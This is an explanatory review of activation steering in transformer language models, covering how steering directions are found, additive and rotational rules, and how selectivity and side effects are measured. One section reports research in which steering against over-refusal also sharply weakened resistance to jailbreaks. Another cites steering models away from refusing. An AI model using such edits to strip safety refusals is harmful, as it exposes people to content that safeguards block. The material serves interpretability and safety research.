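# Activation Steering by Clamping and Additive Shifts: Selectivity and Failure Modes

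## What an activation is and how a steering direction is found

Activation steering changes a neural network's behavior by editing its intermediate results while it runs. The edit leaves the network's weights, the numbers set by training, unchanged, so an engineer can turn it on for one conversation and off for the next. Most of the research is on transformers, the type of network behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. To steer a transformer, a researcher has to choose where in the network to intervene, which direction to steer in, and what rule to apply. The place and direction come first because every rule depends on them.

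### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, traces a token through a transformer. A tokenizer converts "cat" to its number in the model's vocabulary, such as 1777. A lookup table replaces that number with a vector, a long list of numbers that encodes some of the token's meaning and grammar. Each layer of the network in turn transforms the vector, mixing in information from the surrounding text. A final step converts the resulting vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks a token, such as "sleeps", appends it to the text and repeats the process to generate the next one.

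An activation, or hidden state, written h, is the vector that the network computes for one token at one layer. It has the same length at every layer, which is 1,600 numbers in GPT-2-XL, a 2019 OpenAI model used in some of the first steering experiments. A 100-token text in an 80-layer model produces 8,000 activations, and steering may change one of them or thousands.

Layers do not overwrite an activation. They add to it. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token by itself. Leaving aside a rescaling step known as layer normalisation, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at layer ℓ as

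h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

so that the activation at any layer equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added up to that point. This running sum is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compare it to a communication channel: what one layer writes there remains available to all later layers unless something removes it.

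An edit at one layer therefore affects the layers above. If someone adds a vector to h after layer 20, layer 21 and later layers take the altered sum as input and compute different outputs, so the total change soon includes more than the added vector. The change can also shrink. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some MLP neurons and attention heads (the parallel units inside an attention layer) remove what earlier layers added.

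Editing the activation at one token also affects later tokens through attention. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes how attention at a given position draws on that position and all earlier ones, while the MLP draws only on its own position. Editing the fifth token's activation after layer 20 therefore changes what every later token receives from layer 21 upwards, but changes nothing at tokens one to four or in the layers below. The edit can also affect later tokens more slowly through the text itself, because if it changes which word comes out, that word becomes part of the input for everything afterwards.

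### The assumption that a concept has a direction

Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, and the residual stream has no natural axes. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, and the weight matrices along with it, without changing the model's behaviour. Researchers therefore look for a direction that represents a concept such as honesty or politeness, rather than a single number in h. A steering direction, v, is a vector of length one, and the working assumption is that the concept gets stronger or weaker as an activation moves along v.

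The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis says that a network represents every concept it uses as a direction, while the weak form says this only of some concepts. The weak form is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that a concept that failed the test was not one of those it covers. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) propose testing a narrower claim, which steering also requires: that one named concept follows a direction in one model, at one layer, on one set of inputs.

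The narrow claim is well supported for many concepts. Lee and colleagues collect studies that report directions for sentiment, refusal, truthfulness, political leaning, and the latitude and longitude of places. The results depend a good deal on how the concept is defined. In one experiment on a small GPT model trained on records of Othello games, linear classifiers told black stones from white with only 62 to 75% accuracy. Accuracy reached 99% when the researchers had the classifiers tell the player's own stones from the opponent's.

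The strong form is almost certainly false, as Braun concludes and as the counterexamples in Lee and colleagues' survey make plain:

- Days of the week and months of the year lie on a circle in GPT-2-small and Mistral 7B. No straight line runs through the days in order, and a long enough push along any line ends up where there is no day at all.
- Numbers in two-digit addition lie on a spiral in three other models.
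- A type of recurrent network stores token position in concentric shells, like an onion, so that moving outward changes the class and not the intensity.
- For some relations nobody has found a linear form. Country to capital has one in GPT-J and OLMo 7B, company to chief executive does not, and the difference goes with how often the two names occur together in the training text.

Other concepts are partly linear but need more than one direction. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) found the direction that best separated true from false answers in one attention head of LLaMA-7B. They then trained a second classifier restricted to directions at right angles to the first, and it still beat chance, which suggests that truthfulness occupies a subspace. Barez and colleagues similarly argue that a direction that steers refusal need not be the only one that does, or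 capture all of refusal.

Another difficulty arises even where linearity holds, because networks appear to encode many more concepts than an activation has dimensions, an idea called superposition. The directions for these concepts cannot all be at right angles to one another, only nearly so, and pushing an activation along one direction therefore also pushes it slightly along others.

Braun, Krasheninnikov and colleagues thought it plausible that steering sometimes fails because the concept is non-linear (*A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, 2024). In a later thesis, Braun looked at 36 sets of questions about assistant behaviour and personality, and found that steering was more reliable where the wanted and unwanted activations separated more cleanly along the steering direction. This correlation is consistent with the non-linearity explanation but doesn't establish it, because poor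 separation can have other causes.

### Projection

The projection, ρ, measures how far an activation lies along the steering direction. To compute it, multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the products:

ρ = v · h = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + v_d h_d

where d is the number of entries. Every activation then splits into a part along the direction and a remainder at right angles to it:

h = ρv + h⊥

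If an activation has only two entries, h = (5, 0), and the direction is v = (0.6, 0.8), the projection of h onto v is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 3. The part of h along v is 3v = (1.8, 2.4), and the remainder is (3.2, −2.4). In a real model, the remainder has thousands of dimensions and contains nearly all the other information about the token, so two activations with the same projection can differ in almost every other respect.

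The formula gives a distance only if v has length one. Some authors don't rescale their vectors to length one, which multiplies every projection by the vector's length, so a coefficient from one paper may mean something quite different in another. A projection of ρ = 0 means that the activation is at right angles to v, not that it is neutral about the concept. Honest and dishonest text could both have positive projections, so researchers have to learn the dividing line from data.

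### Three ways to find a direction

**Difference of class means.** The simplest recipe is to collect activations from text that shows the wanted behaviour and from text that shows its opposite, average each group, and subtract:

v ∝ mean(h, wanted) − mean(h, unwanted)

then rescale the result to length one. The quality depends on what else differs between the groups. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, kept such differences small by using multiple-choice questions. Each question appears twice, once ending in the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once in the letter of the other answer, and the activations come from the position of that letter. Since the rest of the prompt is identical, most of what has nothing to do with the behaviour cancels out. The direction still depends on the wording. Braun compared seven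 types of prompt and got vectors that pointed in noticeably different directions for the same behaviour, yet steered about equally well.

**Weights of a logistic classifier.** Here the researcher trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart. It computes the probability that an activation belongs to the wanted class as

p = σ(w · h + b)

where w is a vector of weights, b is a constant and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Dividing w by its own length, ‖w‖, gives the steering direction. The classifier also supplies a decision boundary, m, which a difference of means does not. The probability is exactly one half when w · h + b = 0, and that is the case when the projection equals

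m = −b / ‖w‖

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) extracted an honesty direction this way from 50 scenarios. In each scenario, the model had to report on its own failure, once with instructions to be truthful and once with instructions to deflect. The researchers averaged the activations over each response before training the classifier.

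They also found that their direction lay close to the difference of means at every layer. A classifier's direction can differ more from the difference of means, because a classifier only has to separate the groups. It does so best by relying on entries where the activations vary little, even if the centres of the groups lie further apart on others. Li and colleagues compared directions in the attention heads of LLaMA-7B, tuning the strength for each. A score that combines truthfulness with informativeness was 30.5% without steering, 31.2% with random directions, 34.8% with classifier weights and 42.3% with the difference of means. However, the difference of means also moved the model's next-token probabilities further from their usual values than the classifier weights did.

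**A decoder column of a sparse autoencoder.** A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each dᵢ is a column of the SAE's decoder matrix and can serve as v once rescaled to length one. The coefficient fᵢ is the strength of that feature on the current token, and it is zero for most features. The SAE computes fᵢ with separate encoder weights and replaces negative values with zero, so fᵢ is not the projection of the activation onto dᵢ. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) built dictionaries of up to 34 million features for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, including a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. The extraction uses no labelled examples, but someone has to read the texts on which a feature is strong and decide what it stands for.

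All of these methods find directions that correlate with a concept. Lee and colleagues stress that information can be present in an activation without the network using it. Only editing the activation can test whether it does, and a concept may be easy to read at a layer where it can't be changed.

### Early history, 2013 to 2024

Arithmetic on learned vectors is older than today's language models. In word vectors from 2013, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" was close to "queen", and by 2016 researchers were adding smiles to generated faces in much the same way. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, cite two earlier methods for text. One, from 2020, used a separate classifier to adjust a model's activations during generation. The other, from 2022, used gradient descent to find steering vectors and needed a new search for each one.

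In 2023 several groups computed the vector directly instead of searching for it. In June, Li and colleagues published inference-time intervention, which shifts the outputs of selected attention heads towards truthful answers. It raised the combined truthfulness score of Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, from 32.5% to 65.1%. Turner and colleagues followed in August with activation addition, which needs only one pair of prompts. For example, they subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love", scaled the difference, and added it to the residual stream. Adding a wedding vector at the best layer of GPT-2-XL raised the share of completions with wedding-related words from about 2% to over 90%.

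Later that year, Zou and colleagues developed a wider set of techniques, which they called representation engineering, for finding and changing concepts such as honesty and emotion. At the end of the year, Panickssery and colleagues introduced contrastive activation addition. They argued that activation addition did not work consistently across behaviours or prompts, and they replaced its single pair with hundreds of pairs to average out the noise. They tested seven behaviours on Llama 2 Chat, adding the vector at every token after the user's prompt. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues published SAE directions for a commercial model. The models in these experiments are several generations old, but the terms and basic methods are still in use.

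### Four tokens as a worked example

A small invented case makes it possible to compare steering rules on the same numbers. Suppose that v is a direction for honesty at some layer. Activations from dishonest text, the unwanted class, have a mean projection of −3, and those from honest text, the wanted class, have a mean of 3. The decision boundary m is 0, halfway between them. (A real classifier may put it elsewhere.) The model is processing four tokens:

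| Token | Projection ρ | Where it lies | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4 | beyond the unwanted mean | needs correction |
| B | −1 | just below the boundary | needs correction |
| C | 2 | above the boundary, short of the wanted mean | in range |
| D | 5 | beyond the wanted mean | in range |

An in-range activation is one whose projection is already in the range where the wanted behaviour occurs, here above 0. Classifying single tokens is harder than classifying whole responses, because single tokens vary more than averages do. Herbster and colleagues trained their classifier on averages, then checked individual tokens and found that the two classes were still separated. The classification is still statistical. Token A is a clear case, but B is so close to the boundary that a classifier would give it slightly less than even odds of being honest.

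## What selectivity and disturbance mean, and how they are measured

Selectivity is the extent to which an intervention changes only the target behaviour, and only on the inputs that need it. Disturbance is the change it makes to activations or outputs that did not need changing. A good steering rule for the four tokens would move A and B into the honest range and leave C and D where they are. C and D are already in that range, so any movement there counts as disturbance. Whether a token is in range depends on the behaviour, so C may be in range for honesty but well out of range for politeness.

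### Three meanings of "selective"

A researcher who calls an intervention selective may be answering any of three questions:

- Does the edit act only on inputs that need it?
- Does it change only the target behaviour?
- Does it keep activations within the values that the model normally produces?

Steering can act only where correction is needed and still change more than the behavior it targets. Herbster and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B system prompts that told it to conceal its own failures, so every response needed correction. One of their steering rules moved only activations below the decision boundary. It raised average honesty from 24 to 77 on a 100-point scale, but the coherence of the writing fell from 94 to 87.

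In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) report the opposite case. They steered models to refuse fewer harmless requests by adding the same vector for every prompt. In Qwen2.5 7B, a vector computed as a difference of class means raised the share of harmless requests that the model answered from 84% to 94%. Unrelated abilities changed little. Accuracy fell by three points in general knowledge and one point in school mathematics, and neither fall was statistically significant.

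A rule can also act on the wrong inputs even when it applies its test correctly. Herbster and colleagues' classifier learned its boundary from honest and evasive answers about failures. On Llama, activations from ordinary exam questions and requests also fell below or close to that boundary, although they involved no dishonesty. The rule that moves every such activation to a fixed target then lowered the model's scores on general capability tests.

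Almost no edit keeps activations exactly within the values the model normally produces. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that adding a random steering vector almost surely gives an activation that no prompt would produce. Requiring that some prompt produce the activation is a strict standard, because a tiny deviation fails it just as a large one does. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that a wide range of editing methods often push activations outside the natural distribution, which can be harmless or harmful depending on how the network responds. It also proposes a training penalty against divergence, but according to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), the penalty reduces divergence overall without targeting the harmful part.

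An intervention can set activations to values the model naturally produces and still disrupt its behavior. For example, if someone replaced every activation at a layer with those from a different prompt, the model would answer the wrong question. Departing from natural values does seem to matter when the model represents a concept along a curve. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares two ways of steering on questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Steering in a straight line took the outputs far from anything the model normally produces, while steering along the curve on which the model's own activations lie kept them close to natural ones.

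### A share for the four tokens

For the four-token example, a simple fraction can stand for the first meaning, acting only where there is need:

share = (movement of A + movement of B) / (movement of A + B + C + D)

where movement is the size of the change in a token's projection, ignoring its sign. Suppose an edit moves A by 5, B by 2, C by 1 and D not at all. The total movement is 8, of which 7 falls on tokens that needed correction, so the share is 87.5%.

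This share is a teaching device, not an established measure. An edit that moved A from −4 to −3.9 and changed nothing else would score 100% while correcting nothing, so the share means little without the tokens' final positions. It also leaves out movement at right angles to the steering direction, and it counts every unit of movement equally, even though a one-unit push may barely affect the model's next word in one direction and change it completely in another. Published studies mostly measure the model's output instead.

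### What the usual measures miss

**Benchmark accuracy.** Researchers often run a test such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, with and without steering. The test is easy to run and objective, but each answer is a single token, so it can miss problems that appear over hundreds of tokens of free text. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) added vectors for six personas, such as "evil" and "humorous", to Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For every persona except the one that fabricates information, MMLU accuracy stayed within 0.5% of the unsteered score, even at strengths where free text was already incoherent. Scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, did decline, but coherence had already collapsed at weaker settings.

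Steering can also damage abilities that the chosen benchmarks don't test. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) chose coefficients that lost no more than three points on three multiple-choice benchmarks, then ran two tests not used in that choice. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, fell by about 10 points on average, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6%, meaning the models predicted the text less well. The GSM8K figure is rough because it rests on 64 questions, and only 14 of the 56 settings showed a fall that chance could not easily explain.

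**Judged coherence** is a rating, usually from 0 to 100, that a second language model gives each response. It comes closer to what a reader would notice. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), average coherence was 49.3 under steering and about 88 when a prompt asked for the same behaviour. But studies define coherence differently. Izawa and colleagues' judge marked down fabricated claims, whereas *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) instructed its judge to treat coherence as independent of other traits, so a fluent but false response could get full marks.

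Fluency ratings also don't detect when text goes off topic. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, rated fluency and relevance separately, each from 0 to 2. On Gemma 2 2B, the method with the strongest effect on the target lowered relevance by 0.48 points and fluency by only 0.07. Automatic judges can also be unreliable. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, compared an automatic judge's classification of steered answers with that of three people. The judge scored 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect, below the 0.80 they had required.

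**Cross-entropy under the unsteered model.** This measures how improbable the steered text is according to the model without steering. For a response of T tokens,

H = −(1/T) × [log p(y₁) + log p(y₂) + … + log p(y_T)]

where p(y_t) is the probability that the unsteered model gives to token t after everything before it. If every token has a probability of one quarter, H is log 4, or about 1.39. Perplexity is e to the power H, here 4.

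Herbster and colleagues measured perplexity over only the first 50 tokens of each response, to make long and short responses comparable, so their figure cannot reflect later deterioration. Loops are also hard to detect with perplexity, because a phrase that has already appeared three times is easy to predict a fourth time. A harmless change of style, however, raises perplexity. Izawa and colleagues found that perplexity in Qwen rose about equally whether they amplified a persona or suppressed it, though coherence collapsed much faster when they amplified it.

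**KL divergence on unrelated prompts.** Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the model's whole set of next-token probabilities with and without steering:

KL = Σ p(x) × log [p(x) / q(x)]

where p is the unsteered probability of token x, q is the steered one, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. If steering turns an even choice between two words into 71% against 29%, the KL divergence is about 0.1. Averaged over prompts that have nothing to do with the target behaviour, it is a direct measure of disturbance. The average depends on which prompts the researchers pick, and it can hide a few on which the output changes completely. It also has no regard for meaning, so exchanging two synonyms can cost as much as exchanging "yes" and "no".

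Herbster and colleagues measured repetition in two ways: the share of sentences that closely resembled one from an earlier turn of the conversation, and the share of four-word sequences ("4-grams") that had already occurred. Both rise as a conversation gets longer, with or without steering, so they are meaningful only when compared with an unsteered conversation of the same length. Neither measure detects nonsense that doesn't repeat.

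Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma 2 models, and averaged eleven side-effect scores for each method. Side effects generally grew with the effect on the target. Some steering methods beat prompting on AxBench, an earlier benchmark that counts only relevance and fluency as side effects. But on the broader average, any steering method that had a stronger effect than a prompt written for the purpose also had larger side effects. The ranking of methods changed from one side-effect score to another, which an average does not show. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) gives more detail, with matrices of how steering each of 67 behaviours affects the others.

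### Steering against over-refusal

Safety training often leaves a chat model refusing harmless requests, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Goyal and Daumé steered against this over-refusal to see what else would change. Their term for changing only the intended property is specificity, and they divide it into three kinds:

- General specificity means that the model keeps its fluency and unrelated abilities.
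- Control specificity means that it keeps closely related behaviour, in this case refusing requests that really are harmful.
- Robust specificity means that it keeps the related behaviour when the inputs change, in this case when a harmful request follows a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around safety training.

They tested five methods on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The first took a difference of means, the second used the weights of a classifier, and the third trained a vector directly to make the wanted responses likely. The fourth combined training with classification, and the fifth removed from the over-refusal direction whatever it shared with the direction for genuine refusal. Each method had 256 training examples. In the main experiment, these included harmful requests paired with refusals, so that every method had a chance to preserve those refusals. They then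 chose the steering strength that best separated compliance with harmless requests from compliance with harmful ones.

The safety tests used harmful requests, first on their own and then combined with jailbreaks. Applying each of 25 jailbreaks to each of 100 requests gave 2,500 attacks. A classifier trained to detect harmful content scored the answers, and safety is one minus its score. The table gives each model's result before steering and, after the arrow, the range across the five methods.

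| Model | Harmless requests answered | Safety on plain harmful requests | Safety under jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 → 0.88 to 0.94 | 0.97 → 0.87 to 0.98 | 0.55 → 0.25 to 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.84 → 0.88 to 0.94 | 0.88 → 0.85 to 0.93 | 0.60 → 0.42 to 0.55 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.68 → 0.84 to 1.00 | 0.95 → 0.87 to 0.96 | 0.92 → 0.77 to 0.84 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.63 → 0.72 to 0.81 | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.44 to 0.50 |

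General and control specificity mostly held. The only statistically significant failure of general specificity was the directly trained vector on Qwen, which cut MMLU accuracy from 0.62 to 0.33. Control specificity fell by 7 to 10 points in four of the 20 combinations of model and method. Robust specificity failed because safety under jailbreaks fell in all 20. Llama 3.1 8B lost between 35% and 55% of its resistance to jailbreaks. Even the method designed to spare genuine refusal lowered that model's safety under jailbreaks from 0.55 to 0.30.

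Qwen's activations may explain why. When they were plotted along their two main axes of variation, harmful requests with a jailbreak lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful ones did. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer requests that look harmless would then also make it more willing to answer the disguised ones. A two-dimensional plot is not enough to establish this as the cause. A similar problem appeared outside jailbreaks when Goyal and Daumé steered models to trust a supplied text over their own memory. The models could still answer from memory when there was no text, but they became easier to mislead with irrelevant passages.

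Changing the language of the prompts can have a similar effect. Yang and colleagues tested a difference-of-means method on Gemma 2 2B with prompts in English and then in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The effect on the target concept stayed at 0.31 points out of 2, but the loss of relevance grew from 0.27 to 0.61 points and the loss of fluency from 0.26 to 0.58. Measuring only the effect on the target concept in the new languages would therefore have missed the larger losses. Relevance fell more in the other languages than in English for 11 of the 13 methods compared.

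### Random vectors as a control

Even when steering changes the target behaviour and little else, the direction may not represent the concept, because any large enough change to the activations might do the same. Researchers usually check this by steering with a random vector of equal length. Luo and colleagues show that a larger effect from the steering vector is only weak evidence that it is specific to the concept, though researchers often call it specific on that basis.

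One reason is that random directions are usually almost at right angles to the steering vector. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. In a space of d dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 1/√d with any given direction. In Qwen3 14B, the cosines between random directions and a steering vector had a standard deviation of 0.014. If a steering vector beats random directions, that rules out only alternatives that have almost nothing in common with it.

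The other reason is that equal length does not mean an equal dose. For a small push of length c along a direction v,

KL ≈ ½ × c² × vᵀFv

where F, the Fisher information matrix, describes how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to small changes in each direction. Suppose that vᵀFv is 0.2 for the steering direction and 0.002 for a random one. A push of length one then causes a KL divergence of 0.1 along the steering direction and 0.001 along the random one, which would need a push ten times as long to disturb the output equally. The random vector loses this contest whether or not the steering vector has anything to do with the concept.

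Luo and colleagues therefore adjusted the length of every control vector until it caused the same KL divergence on neutral prompts, between 0.09 and 0.11. They used 128 questions on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user regardless of the facts. A contrastive vector against sycophancy raised Qwen3 14B's preference for the wanted answers by 4.23 on their scale. The 320 random vectors averaged 1.12, and none reached 4.23. Random vectors that disrupted the output equally therefore produced 26.5% of the effect on average, which an equal-length control could easily have missed. Reversing the steering vector gave −3.90, so direction still mattered a great deal.

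A harder control used the same pairs of examples but swapped the wanted and unwanted members of randomly chosen pairs before averaging. Four of the 320 shuffled vectors outperformed the real one, so the real vector failed the significance test that the researchers had fixed in advance. But the swapping had not reliably removed the concept. A quarter of the shuffled vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the real vector, and the four that outperformed it were all above 0.8. Across all the controls, directions with a cosine of about 0.3 produced 73% of the effect. The real vector clearly outperforms unrelated directions, but a wide range of neighbouring directions do nearly as well, at least for this behaviour at one layer of one model.

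Raj found a clearer difference between real and control vectors in 109 settings across four models. The real vectors changed the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average, while the equal-length, shuffled and KL-matched controls all averaged near zero. The two studies may conflict less than they appear to. Raj averaged over steering for and against each behaviour, which cancels any effect that moves the score the same way in both cases. Shuffled vectors also point towards the real one about as often as away from it, so their average can be near zero even if many of them have large effects.

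A random control cannot establish which concept a direction represents. Luo and colleagues took 64 facts and wrote two prompts for each, one from a user who had the fact wrong and one from a user who had it right. They steered Qwen3 14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite against sycophancy and scored each model in two ways. All four scores improved with mistaken users, but three fell with users who were right, which looks more like contradicting people than correcting errors. One of Qwen's scores did not fall, but three people who rated its free-form answers found little improvement. Both of DeepSeek's scores fell with users who were right, but in free text it gave mistaken users the right fact 17 percentage points more often, with no loss for users who were right.

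## Adding the same vector everywhere

The simplest steering rule adds a fixed multiple of the steering direction to every activation at the chosen layer:

h′ = h + αv

The coefficient α sets the size of the shift, and its sign determines whether the concept gets stronger or weaker. Since αv doesn't depend on h, an additive shift adds a constant to the layer's output. This takes almost no compute, and it shifts every token by the same amount, whether or not the token needs correction.

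### What happens to the projections

The direction v has length one, so v · v = 1 and the new projection is

ρ′ = v · (h + αv) = ρ + α

while the remainder h⊥ stays as it was. Every projection moves by α, and so does the mean. The tokens keep their order along v and their distances from one another, so their spread doesn't change either.

With α = 3, tokens A, B, C and D move from −4, −1, 2 and 5 to −1, 2, 5 and 8. B crosses the boundary, but A is still on the wrong side. C was already in range and now lies beyond the wanted mean of 3. D is now 5 units beyond that mean, past the range where honest text usually falls. C and D account for half of the total movement of 12, so 50% of the movement went where it was needed.

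An additive shift moves every token's activation by the same amount, so the share of movement that goes to tokens needing correction always equals the fraction of tokens that need it. Changing the coefficient α doesn't improve this share, because it scales the needed and unneeded movement alike. If only one token in twenty needs correction, 95% of the movement is disturbance. This is the main argument for rules that test each activation before changing it.

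A stronger shift would correct A but move D far past the wanted mean. A shift of just over 4 would take A across the boundary, and a shift of 7 would take it to the wanted mean but would also take D to 12. Shifts of this size are common. Contrastive activation addition with a multiplier of one adds the whole difference between the class means, which is 6 in the example. This moves a token at the unwanted mean to the wanted mean, and a token already at the wanted mean to 9.

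Shifting every activation by the same amount along v doesn't change how much the projections of honest and dishonest tokens overlap. After a shift of 3, a classifier with its boundary at 0 labels a token honest if its original projection was above −3. Moving the boundary to −3 without steering would give the same labels.

### Length and angle

Adding a vector changes an activation's length as well as its projection. The new length follows from

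‖h′‖² = ‖h‖² + 2αρ + α²

and the cosine of the angle between the activation and v goes from ρ/‖h‖ to (ρ + α)/‖h′‖. If all four tokens start with a length of 10, a shift of 3 has these effects:

| Token | Projection | Length | Angle to v |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4 → −1 | 10 → 9.2 | 114° → 96° |
| B | −1 → 2 | 10 → 10.1 | 96° → 79° |
| C | 2 → 5 | 10 → 11.0 | 78° → 63° |
| D | 5 → 8 | 10 → 11.8 | 60° → 47° |

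A gets shorter because the added vector cancels part of it. The in-range tokens C and D lengthen the most. The tokens all turn by similar angles, 13° to 17°, but only because they started with the same length. If A had a length of 100 and the same projection of −4, adding the same vector would turn it by less than 2°.

Angles matter because the layer normalisation in front of each attention and MLP part rescales its input to a standard size, so these parts respond mainly to an activation's direction. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested whether concepts are also encoded in direction. They trained linear classifiers to recognise truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. One classifier received the full activation, another the activation rescaled to length one, and a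 third only its length.

Rescaling changed the accuracy by less than one percentage point in all 28 combinations of model and dataset. Classifiers that used only length scored between 45% and 58%, close to guessing. On one sentiment dataset, the length-only classifier for Llama 3.1 8B scored 53.4%, while the other two scored 92.5% and 92.4%. At least for these concepts, nearly all the information a linear classifier can use is in the angle.

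The activation's length still affects the model's computation. Normalisation rescales only the copy that each sublayer takes as input, so the longer vector stays in the residual stream. Whatever later layers add is then smaller relative to that vector and changes its direction less.

### Strength relative to the activation

A coefficient of 3 is a strong push on an activation of length 10 and a negligible one on an activation of length 1,000. Raj therefore reports a relative strength, η, alongside α. For a steering direction of length one it is

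η = |α| / r

where r is the average length of the unsteered activations at that layer. The same α of 3 gives η = 0.3 in the first case and 0.003 in the second.

The average activation length varies a good deal within a single model. In *Selective Steering*, Dang and Ngo (2026) found that in Qwen2.5 7B it grows rapidly in the early layers, plateaus in the middle and rises steeply near the output. A coefficient that works at layer 10 may therefore have little effect at layer 25. The average length also varies between models, and Aparin and Gaintseva had to search a much wider range of coefficients for Gemma 2 9B than for the others.

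Relative strength is a better guide to damage than α, though it's still an average over tokens. Aparin and Gaintseva found that, among generated tokens, the standard deviation of activation length was 11 to 16% of the mean in instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models and 21% in Gemma 2 9B. Activation length varies far more among prompt tokens, largely because the first token's activation in Llama and Qwen models can be many times longer than the rest, so an additive shift barely changes its direction.

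### Rotating instead of adding

If the angle carries the concept, it seems natural to turn each activation towards v and keep its length. One way is to set the cosine to a chosen target, γ:

h′ = ‖h‖ × (γv + √(1−γ²) u)

where u is the remainder h⊥ rescaled to length one. With γ = 0.5, every activation ends up at 60° to v, however long it is and wherever it started.

Aparin and Gaintseva compared several such rules with addition, always steering three quarters of the way up the model. The simplest variant adds αv and then rescales the result to the original length. It behaved almost exactly like plain addition, so restoring the length helps little by itself. Rotating every activation by the same angle was worse, and made perplexity rise much faster at high strengths.

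Setting every token to the same target angle had a strong effect on the concept but also did a lot of damage. The table shows averages over the models and datasets. Gain is the change in the target behaviour in percentage points, and perplexity is given as a multiple of the unsteered value.

| Target cosine γ | Gain | Perplexity, original length | Perplexity, length × 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 1.10 | 1.12 |
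| 0.3 | 6.03 | 1.71 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 6.72 | 7.98 | 6.21 |
| 0.7 | 3.45 | 151.8 | 83.5 |

At γ = 0.7, making the activation 20% longer nearly halved the perplexity and changed the gain by less than 1.5 points. Aparin and Gaintseva conclude that angle controls the concept and length controls stability. That may be right, but no one would use text whose perplexity has risen 84-fold. The more practical result is that raising γ from 0.3 to 0.5 adds 0.7 points of gain and more than quadruples perplexity.

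Aparin and Gaintseva suspect that strong rotation removes other information from the activation, and the geometry is consistent with this. Rotating an activation that starts perpendicular to v until its cosine similarity with v is γ = 0.7 shrinks its perpendicular component to 71% of its original length. That component holds nearly everything else about the token. Addition can reach the same angle without changing the perpendicular component, by making the activation 40% longer. When they computed a separate α for each token to match the target angle, addition kept perplexity lower and MMLU accuracy higher than rotation did at high strengths.

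Dang and Ngo argue for rotation. Their method rotates activations within a plane that contains the steering direction and changes nothing outside that plane, so each activation keeps exactly the same length. It acts only at layers where the two class means have projections of opposite sign. They steered eight models away from refusing and tested them on five capability benchmarks, using 100 questions from each. Plain addition cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on mathematical word problems from 85% to 64%, and Qwen2.5 3B's from 88% to 0%. With selective rotation, both models scored 88%.

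This comparison puts addition at a disadvantage, because Dang and Ngo tried it at a single strength instead of searching for a good one. In the two Gemma models, addition brought nearly every capability score to zero, which suggests that the added vector was far too large. The experiments also change the rotation and the choice of layers together. Dang and Ngo attribute part of their advantage over an older rotation method, Angular Steering, to its failure to preserve the activation's length. But the formula they give for Angular Steering does preserve length, since it removes the part of the activation inside the plane and replaces it with one of the same size. The methods differ in that Angular Steering turns every activation to the same final angle, while Dang and Ngo's method turns every activation by the same amount.

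Both kinds of rotation move in-range tokens, because neither includes a check for whether a token needs correcting. Rotating by a fixed angle moves them along with the rest, much as addition does. Rotating to a fixed angle turns them away from v if they already point more strongly along v than the target requires.

### How far a model can be steered

Raj asked how strong an additive shift can be before its side effects exceed a set limit. Raj tested the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B on seven behaviours: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), survival instinct, preference for immediate reward, and coordination with other AI systems. Steering each model for and against each behaviour gives 56 combinations.

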